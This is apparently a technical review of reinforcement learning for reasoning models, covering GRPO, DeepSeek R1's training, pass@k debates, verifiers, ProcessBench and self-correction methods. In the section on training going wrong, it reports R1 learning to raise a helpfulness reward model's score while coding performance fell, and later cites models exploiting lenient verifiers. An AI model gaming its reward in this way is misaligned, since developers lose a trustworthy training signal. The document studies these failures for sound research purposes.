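Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

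| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect on training. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no training signal. This limits what the model can learn from very hard questions. If it solves a question 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance ($0.99^{16}$) that all 16 attempts in a group fail.

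The size of each update has a limit too. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

minus a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The "clip" function keeps $\rho_i$ between the two bounds, so a good attempt gains nothing more from becoming likelier once $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model to predict the reward from a partly written response. That prediction is hard for long traces, because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

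R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Use of "wait" spiked after step 8,000, which the developers describe as an "aha moment". At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, after which both response length and accuracy jumped. The new limit may partly explain the apparent "aha moment".

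R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1 itself, the developers used four stages:

1. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand R1-Zero traces that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational style.
2. They ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They used the resulting model to write the 600,000 reasoning examples described above, added the 200,000 other examples, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the combined set.
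4. They ran reinforcement learning once more, adding scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from models trained to predict them.

AIME accuracy after the four stages was 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. The finished model, R1, scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero. The extra stages improved general usefulness far more. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended responses, R1 won 87.6% of comparisons and R1-Zero won 24.7%. Assuming a price of two dollars per GPU-hour, the developers estimated that R1-Zero cost $202,000, the fine-tuning data $10,000 and R1 $82,000. These figures exclude the cost of training the base model.

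### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A model's accuracy can double because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now succeeds more often on problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, with k as high as 1,024. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

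$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

On a benchmark of two problems, a model might solve one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time before training, then 90% and 0% of the time afterwards. Average accuracy would rise from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 would fall from over 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, code and visual problems, the trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The base models could solve almost every problem that their trained versions could. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. A distilled model, by contrast, stayed ahead of its base at every k tested, as one would expect if it had learned something from its teacher.

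#### Objections

A lucky guess counts as a solution in pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 tries. Models do not guess uniformly, but base models give more varied answers, which makes them more likely to hit the right one by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On AIME, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge for the base model, and four of six for the trained model. These results are reassuring, but they cover very few problems. The results on code are stronger evidence, since a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

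Other researchers accept these results but doubt that they apply to all reinforcement learning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites two replies from 2025. ProRL trained for much longer, and Yuan and colleagues experimented with tasks that combine known skills. Both reported behaviour that the base model did not produce even after extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a reason why ordinary training rarely produces such behaviour. If the base model cannot solve a problem, there are no successful attempts to reinforce, as in a GRPO group where every attempt fails. On this view, training needs some outside structure, such as a sequence of problems that leads up to the hard ones.

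#### Evidence from 2026

Most of the newer results support Yue and colleagues on ordinary training runs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small Qwen model got 29 GSM8K problems right only after training, but the base model could also solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from formatting, though longer training modestly improved reasoning.

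*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain from reinforcement learning as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. Such gains were rare. The rule can still count problems the base model sometimes solves, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. Other gains came from finishing within the token limit or answering correctly more often.

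The most informative experiment is in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026). A base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote solutions, but wherever its preferred next token differed from that of its trained counterpart, the program used the trained model's choice. The models differed on only about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 per response, but this hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on 120 AIME problems.

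| Share of problems solved within | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model lost its lead only at 256 attempts. At that point the hybrid solved more problems than either model, but its lead was statistically significant only over the trained model and not quite significant over the base model. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model useful choices, and the loss of coverage was at least partly a separate side effect.

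This does not settle whether the ability was new. An expert could change 4% of the words in a student's proof and still supply every idea in it. Zhang and colleagues do not say that training created solutions the base model could never have reached.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an "ability". If training raises a model's success on a problem from 1 in 250 to 1 in 2, the model has gained no new ability by Yue and colleagues' measure, because the base model could already solve the problem, but someone who receives only one answer would say that it has. The evidence makes it likely that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, and that longer or better-sequenced training can sometimes do more. *DeepSeek-R1* explains its model's success in a similar way: the base model had seen many worked solutions on the web and could produce plausible candidates,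 which reinforcement learning then selected and strengthened.

### Signs that training has gone wrong

A model can learn the style of long reasoning without the substance, so longer traces don't necessarily mean better reasoning. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps from their training traces, the student model wrote nine times as many tokens as before training and used 45 times as many reflective words, but its average accuracy fell slightly, to 53.5%. Plotting accuracy and length together for successive versions of the model can reveal this problem. If length keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, further training is only increasing the compute each answer takes. The share of responses that hit the token limit is also worth recording, since a model can gain accuracy just by finishing more often.

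Loss of variety is harder to notice, because accuracy on single attempts may still be rising. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes "entropy collapse", in which a model becomes overconfident early in training and stops exploring. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 responses from the base model had 15.6 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, did not restore the lost coverage in Yue and colleagues' tests. The loss of variety matters most to someone who plans to draw many attempts and pick the best, or to train the model further.

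*Flat-RLVR* (2026) measures the loss by sampling each problem 256 times before and after training. It counts problems that only the base model solved as forgotten, and problems that only the trained model solved as newly solved. Chance affects both counts, since a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Comparing two separate sets of 256 samples from the base model would show how many problems appear forgotten or newly solved by chance.

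A model may also learn to earn rewards by a shortcut. During R1's training, one of the reward models scored responses for helpfulness. Its scores kept rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell, because R1 was learning what raised the score. The developers then used such scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The usual sign of this problem is that the reward rises while scores on an independent test fall. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit, but it still rewards lucky guesses. R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, where a guess often succeeds.

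### What a correct answer reinforces

Better accuracy after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that a model reasons more deeply, because the reward gives each trace a single advantage that applies to everything in it.

As the first section explained, a direct calculation of 17 × 24 earns the same reward as one that first gets 398 and then corrects it. Training therefore reinforces the mistake along with the correction. An attempt that adds 340 and 68 correctly but then miscopies the result gets a negative advantage, so its correct steps become less likely. Over thousands of questions, much of this misplaced reinforcement and penalty averages out, and habits that often accompany correct answers become more common, including some that don't help produce them.

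The trained model almost always began its responses with "Alright, I have this problem". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright", its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain from training. Starting with "Alright, I" gave 11.6%, so the second word brought no further benefit, even though training had reinforced it just as strongly.

Adding reflective words alone did harm: forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain section breaks lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but it had apparently learned where a pause was useful, while the rule inserted "Wait" regardless. In 38 successful hybrid responses, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary words, and under 3% were openings, pauses and similar markers. These shares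 don't measure how much each kind of token contributed to the gain, since one well-placed "Wait" may matter more than a hundred changes of wording.

An outcome reward does not even require the written reasoning to have produced the answer, a problem named in the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). A model that recalled 408 and wrote steps it did not use would get the same reward as one that calculated it.

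## Finding out that an answer is wrong

Training with verifiable rewards requires a known answer or a program that can check answers, but users of the trained model usually have neither. Before the model can correct a mistake, something has to show that the answer is wrong, and a judgement from the same model may well share the answer's faults.

### Where the feedback comes from

The table lists six sources of feedback, starting with the one that depends most on the model itself.

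| Source | What it can detect | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own critique | Slips it recognises on a second look | One more call | Approves a mistake it would make again |
| Agreement among its samples | Answers that change from one attempt to the next | A full solution per sample | Approves a mistake that most samples share |
| A second model | Mistakes that only the first model tends to make | A call to another model | Misses mistakes that both models make |
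| A trained verifier | Errors like those in its training data | Labels and training, then one call | Misjudges unfamiliar kinds of problem |
| Tools and tests | Wrong calculations, crashes, failed test cases | Little computing, but someone must write the tests | Passes a fault that no test covers |
| A proof checker | Any invalid step in a formal proof | Translation into a formal language | Rejects sound mathematics over its formal wording |

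*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured self-critique in eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Across all checks, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers (the recall) and left 74.9% of right ones alone (the specificity). At these rates, the more answers are right, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a critic flags about 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 23 of the 90 right ones, so about three in four flags are false alarms.

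Asking a model how confident it is takes even less computation, but its stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three exam answers to their writers' ages. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. This was a case study of three short texts and did not test reasoning.

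Taking a majority vote among samples amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. If a problem has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of five independent samples is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and the agreement among samples makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

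A second model helps catch errors to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly warns that if a language model supplies the reward during training, a final evaluation by a judge from the same model family is circular.

Tools such as calculators and interpreters can check whether arithmetic is correct, but not whether the model chose the right calculation. A calculator shows that 340 + 68 = 398 is wrong. But if a problem asks how many pencils are in 17 boxes of 24 and the model writes 17 + 24 instead of 17 × 24, an interpreter returns 41 without reporting an error.

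Proof checkers are the strictest method. Lean, the best known, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Their weakness is that the formal proof may not match the ordinary-language one that people read. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each proof step in both forms and ran Lean on the formal version. Claude Opus 5 then judged 100 of the proofs without seeing the labels from Lean, and gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect, so a pass from Lean was far more informative than a failure.

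### Verifiers for answers and for steps

An outcome verifier, or outcome reward model, gives one score to a whole solution. To train one, developers sample many solutions to problems with known answers, label each by whether its final answer is right, and train a model to predict the label. The labels are easy to produce, but a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning is labelled correct.

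A process verifier, or process reward model, scores each step. According to *Apodex Discovery* (2026), Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps in mathematics, and Lightman and colleagues then showed that step labels produced much stronger verifiers. These labels are hard to get. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark about 800,000 steps for a dataset called PRM800K.

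Math-Shepherd, a later method, avoids human marking. From each step $i$, a model writes $N$ continuations, and the step's label is the share that reach the known answer $a^*$:

$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} = a^*]$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the answer at the end of continuation $j$. In the 17 × 24 example, all eight continuations from "340 + 68" might reach 408, which gives a label of 1. From the wrong sum, 398, a model that never checks its work would reach 408 in none of them. A model that does check might recover in five of eight, and the wrong step would get 0.63. So the better the model is at reflection, the less its continuations reveal about the step.

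Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise two further objections in *ProcessBench*. The labels depend on which model writes the continuations, so they may not suit steps written by another model. Models also often reach the right answer through a wrong step.

Lean is a third source of labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label the steps before the first failure correct and the rest incorrect. Because of the false alarms, they dropped proofs whose first failure looked like a problem with the formal wording, which left 10,634 proofs. Their verifier, a version of Qwen3-4B, takes only ordinary language as input. It writes out its reasoning, then labels each step. For a proof that contains an error, most of its reward is the share of correct steps it labels correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect, so a verifier that labels every step correct gets zero for that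 part.

They also trained the same base model with reinforcement learning to solve problems instead of checking proofs. Its accuracy on its own validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but the share of proofs in which it labelled every step correctly barely changed (from 48.2% to 48.3%). At least for this small model, further training in reasoning did not improve its feedback.

### ProcessBench

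ProcessBench tests whether a model can name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve models, to problems from school to olympiad level. Steps after the first error don't count, because a step can follow correctly from a wrong one.

One problem asks for a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with cos $n$° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. The correct answer to the test is to identify this step. The later steps are valid but give 28 instead of 152.

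People with doctoral-level mathematics marked the solutions, with reference answers to help them. Each solution needed three matching judgements from at most five annotators, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because the annotators did not agree. The score combines accuracy on solutions with an error, $a_e$, and accuracy on fully correct ones, $a_c$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\, a_e\, a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

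A verifier that approves everything scores zero. One that locates half the errors and approves 90% of correct solutions scores 64%.

The annotations also show that a right final answer doesn't guarantee that every step is correct. Among solutions with right final answers, 3.5% had a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad problems. These solutions came from open models of 2024, so the shares for current models may be quite different.

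| Verifier | Year | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B (labels from continuations) | 2024 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K (human labels) | 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2024 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 2024 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 2024 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 2026 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on Lean labels | 2026 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 2026 | 83.0 |
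| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 2026 | 79.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 2026 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 2026 | 84.9 |

The 2024 rows, from Zheng and colleagues, are out of date, and the 2026 rows are from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. An untrained model with 4 billion parameters now scores higher than GPT-4o did. Verifiers trained without human step labels still score poorly on this benchmark. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and reports a very low F1 for a verifier trained on pseudo-labels.

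The 2026 scores are not directly comparable with o1-mini's 87.9, so they don't show that checking has got worse since 2024. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first wrong paragraph, while the 2026 prompt asked for a label on every step. Scores also depend on the rules for a missing justification, which ProcessBench counts as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Differences of a few points among the top scores probably reflect such details more than ability.

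#### From benchmark to use

A good ProcessBench score also doesn't guarantee a useful verifier. On IMO-GradingBench, which has human-graded proofs for 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K had a balanced accuracy of 57.0%, where guessing would give 50%. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were fully correct. When it had to pick one proof out of 16, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, against 32.4% for a random choice. The verifier trained on Lean labels picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, which is still a small gain. The four commercial models in the study had balanced accuracies of 81% to 85%, but the researchers did not report how well these models picked proofs.

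Even strong models may make the same mistakes. On the 200 proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues held out, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26. Some of the labels used to score them could be wrong, though. In an audit of the two largest classes of mathematical error, the judge found 26 of 60 flagged steps sound.

Checking a proof repeatedly can catch more errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight passes of a trained verifier accept it, and reports an F1 of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. If each pass misses a flaw 60% of the time, and the passes are independent, all eight miss it only 1.7% of the time. But the rule also increases false alarms, since a verifier that wrongly rejects a sound proof in 3% of passes would reject 22% of sound proofs over eight passes. Passes by the same model are not fully independent, so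 both figures overstate the effect of repetition.

A verifier that works well can improve results a lot. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that having a language model choose among several attempts raised scores from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME and from 23.5% to 33.0% on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software repairs. Choosing among candidate actions at each step of an agent's work helped less. Increasing the number of candidates per step from one to nine raised success on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, from 49.8% to 54.3%.

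Whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones matters most when its scores are used as a training reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found in its tests that models learned to exploit verifiers that accepted too many wrong answers, while verifiers that rejected too many correct ones only weakened the training signal.

### Detecting, locating and correcting

A model can detect that an answer is wrong without locating the mistake. It can also replace a wrong answer without detecting a mistake, by solving the problem again. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they measure only final accuracy.

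Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where it was. GPT-4, the best of five models, was right on 52.9% of the traces when asked about each step separately, but on only 39.8% when given the whole trace at once. Across models, asking about each step also produced more false alarms on traces without a mistake, probably because every extra call was another chance for one.

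For the correction test, the researchers told PaLM 2 which step was wrong. The model went back to that step, sampled a different one and continued from there.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
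| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

The random locations are a baseline for how many corrections come from just trying again. Compared with that baseline, the true location at least doubled the correction rate on three tasks and raised it by about 70% on the other two. In simulations, going back started to help on most tasks once 60% to 70% of the locations were right. A small classifier, tested on each task after training on the other four, located errors more accurately than prompting on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was only 6% to 38%.

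These models are old, though locating mistakes remained hard for some time. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first mistake even when they could see a reference solution. Samanta and colleagues got a more hopeful result by having models write one complete step at a time, telling them when an answer was wrong, and asking for the first wrong step. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the chosen locations had no mistake before them, compared with 17% to 67% when the same reasoning appeared as continuous text. The reference location was a consensus of three Claude models, which agreed unanimously 68% of the time, so the comparison between formats is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

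A new attempt from a clean prefix was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one from a prefix that still contained the mistake. Part of that gap may arise because some mistakes are easier both to find and to fix. Tyen and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because it changes the mistake location for the same set of traces.

#### Do weaker models correct more?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors. Three models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then reviewed their wrong answers.

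| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected without help | Corrected with a location hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |

Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which a second look doesn't fix. This may be true, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 answers, and the 95% confidence interval (6% to 35%) includes both of the other models' rates. The models also faced different problems in the second round. The few that DeepSeek got wrong were probably harder on average, and any model might correct fewer of those. The models themselves also labelled the error types.

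The evidence that detection and correction are separate abilities is more convincing. Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected, which was possible because detection and correction were separate calls and the correction prompt asked the model to check every step. But Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so GPT-3.5's 81.5% detection rate could partly reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong. Li also reports that hints about an error's location hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 with the hints. The models wrote these hints themselves, so any harm from them doesn't conflict with the benefit of being given the true location.

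#### When the model has the answer

*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) gave eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters even more help. After a wrong answer, the model received its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer. It then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

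The researchers argue that a model that fails with the answer in hand would also fail without it. But writing a useful hint that conceals the answer is a different skill from finding one's own mistake, which weakens the argument. A model might locate the error and still write a vague hint. On the other hand, some of the 4.4 points may come from the second attempt alone, and a retry without a hint would have shown how many. The researchers tested only small models.

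### What early location is worth

Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. By the $p^n$ calculation from the section on prompting, an attempt succeeds with probability $0.8^{40}$, about 1 in 7,500. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, ask when a model can succeed more often than this by keeping its failed attempts in context and reflecting on them.

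They picture the possible solutions as a tree. Each node is a partial solution, or prefix, with up to $W$ possible next steps, and a complete attempt is a path of at most $n$ steps. Their model of the search rests on these assumptions:

- **Support.** From any correct prefix, the model takes a correct next step with probability at least $\gamma$.
- **Reflection.** After a failed attempt, reflection marks one step as wrong. Once the same first mistake has appeared in $m_r$ failed attempts, reflection marks exactly that step with probability at least $p_r$. Otherwise it marks a later wrong step.
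- **Reachability.** A new attempt may start from any earlier prefix, but never from one that contains a marked step.

Marks change the model's choices through an update rule. If $\ell_0(a \mid x, h)$ is the model's original score (the logit) for step $a$ after prefix $h$ on problem $x$, the score after the attempts in context $C_t$ is

$$\ell(a \mid x, C_t, h) = \ell_0(a \mid x, h) - \eta\, n(h, a; C_t)$$

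where $n(h,a;C_t)$ counts how often reflection has marked that step and $\eta$ is the size of the update. Each mark multiplies the step's weight by $e^{-\eta}$. Say a model chooses between two wrong steps with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 and a correct one with 0.1, and $\eta$ is 0.5. After four marks on each wrong step, their weights are 0.081 and 0.041, and the correct step's probability is 0.1 ÷ 0.222, or 45%.

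#### Late and early location

Marking an early mistake rules out everything that follows from it, so it eliminates far more than marking a mistake near the end. Wolf and colleagues consider solutions of $n$ steps in which each wrong prefix in the first half has at least two continuations. They prove that if reflection marks only steps in the second half until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, the probability of a correct first step stays the same for $2^{n/2}$ attempts, or about a million for 40 steps.

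They conclude that late location has no asymptotic advantage over independent sampling. It could still help somewhat, because the later steps could improve. But the success rate can't exceed the probability that an attempt from the start gets its first 20 steps right, which by the same argument is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%. That ceiling also falls exponentially as solutions get longer.

With early location, the main theorem states that the search finds a correct solution with probability at least $1-\delta$ within

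$$T = \tilde{O}\!\left(nW\Big[m_r + \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\eta\, p_r}\Big] + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{p_r^2}\right)$$

attempts, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The number grows polynomially with the length and the number of options, and no longer exponentially.

The hidden factors are large. Suppose each step has three options, $\eta = 0.5$, and reflection finds the first mistake half the time from the first failure on. For a 40-step solution, the paper's proofs, with their constants included, guarantee a 90% chance of success after about 17,000 attempts, which is about as many as independent sampling needs. For 80 steps, the guarantee takes about 37,000 attempts, while independent sampling needs about 130 million. The guaranteed figures are upper bounds, so a search could finish much sooner, but the proven advantage appears only for long solutions.

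Small delays in locating an error are tolerable. Under some further assumptions, a delay of up to $\Delta$ steps multiplies the main term by $1 + W + \dots + W^{\Delta}$, which is 40 for $W = 3$ options and $\Delta = 3$ steps. Occasionally marking a correct step as wrong does less harm, since the number of attempts grows in proportion to how often each correct step can be marked.

#### Tests on real models

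Wolf and colleagues inserted one error into chains of arithmetic and into equations, then asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to name the first wrong step. The model often named it correctly and occasionally chose a later step. This supports the reflection assumption for short, regular problems where each step is easy to check.

They then studied two distilled R1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on AIME 2025. They cut traces every 1,000 tokens and had the model answer 100 times from each cut. The share of right answers generally rose in successful traces, with some reversals, and stayed low and fluctuated in failed ones. In the successful traces, most changes in that share from one "Wait" to the next were small, some were negative and a few were large gains. This fits the theory, but it would fit many others too, because a trace chosen for ending in success will almost inevitably show a rising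 success rate.

The reachability assumption held up poorly. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model always chose its most probable token, 83% of its failed traces returned to reasoning it had already rejected, compared with 44% for a 14-billion-parameter model. With random sampling, the shares fell to 48% and 28%. Wolf and colleagues describe these loops as a major cause of failure and the assumption as an ideal.

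Another assumption, which gets less attention, is that errors are detected perfectly. The search stops as soon as an attempt is correct, and reflection acts only on incorrect attempts. The models in Samanta and colleagues' study flagged a quarter of correct answers as wrong, and a search with the same error rate would sometimes discard the correct solution. The context is also finite. R1-Zero's limit of 65,536 tokens has room for about 30 attempts of 2,000 tokens each, far fewer than the thousands in the guarantee.

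The theory is most useful for explaining why the position of the first mistake matters so much. Whether real models locate that mistake often enough has to be measured, and none of these tests measures $p_r$ for a model's own mistakes in long traces. The closest figure is from Samanta and colleagues, who found that the prefix was clean 36% to 90% of the time. This is a generous estimate, because pointing to a step before the first mistake also leaves a clean prefix, but in the theory that counts as marking a correct step.

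## Revising an answer after feedback

Feedback is only useful if the model acts on it, and acting on mistaken feedback can ruin a correct answer. Most systems that revise across passes run some version of this loop:

1. The model writes an answer, $y_0$.
2. The model or an outside source gives feedback $f_t$ on the current answer, $y_t$.
3. If the feedback reports no problem, or the rounds have run out, the loop stops and returns $y_t$.
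4. Otherwise, the model writes a revision based on the question, $y_t$ and $f_t$.
5. A rule decides whether the revision replaces $y_t$. The loop then goes back to step 2.

### Self-Refine, Reflexion and CRITIC

Three methods carry out these steps differently. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model for every step. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model start again with notes on its earlier failures. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the model tools to check its answer.

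| Step | Self-Refine | Reflexion | CRITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The model's own critique, which should name a passage and a concrete change | A pass or fail from an evaluator, which the model turns into a written reflection | The model's critique after it has searched the web or run code |
| Revision | Uses all earlier drafts and critiques | A new attempt, with up to three past reflections in the prompt | Uses the latest answer and critique |
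| Acceptance | Every revision, by default | Every new attempt | Every revision |
| Stop | When the critique signals it, or after four rounds | When the evaluator passes the attempt, or the trials run out | When the critique finds no fault, the answer stops changing, or the rounds run out |

None of the three normally compares the new answer with the old one before accepting it.

Self-Refine worked best on tasks that depend on style and coverage. GPT-4's preference score on dialogue rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The main weakness was the feedback. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics problems, although only about 75% of its first answers were right, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases in mathematics and code where revision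 had failed. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested a bad fix in 61%. The model failed to carry out good advice in only 6%.

Reflexion suits tasks that allow several trials. In one household game, the model had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug but never managed to use the lamp, so it failed the trial. In its reflection, it noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and in the next trial it went there first. With notes like this, the model completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

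For programming, the evaluator is a set of tests that the model writes itself. Revising with this feedback raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from 80% to 91%, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on a similar set called MBPP. The tests explain much of the difference, since 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1% on HumanEval. In addition, 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the tests were correct.

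Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the loop on 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language. Accuracy was 60% without revision, 68% with the full method, and 52% when the model reflected without running tests. The last result suggests that a model will damage good code when it doesn't know whether the code works. But the 68% and 52% results each differ from the 60% baseline by only four problems, so this is weak evidence by itself.

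Gou and colleagues tested how much the tools add. On a set of factual questions, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 62.0% when it could search the web, and to 55.2% when it had to supply the evidence from memory. On GSM8K, where it wrote programs, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with an interpreter and to 77.0% without one. Search provided facts the model lacked, but ChatGPT could work out most of what the interpreter provided from the code alone. The older text-davinci-003 benefited more from the interpreter, gaining 2.1 points with it and losing 1.8 without it.

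### Loops that know the correct answer

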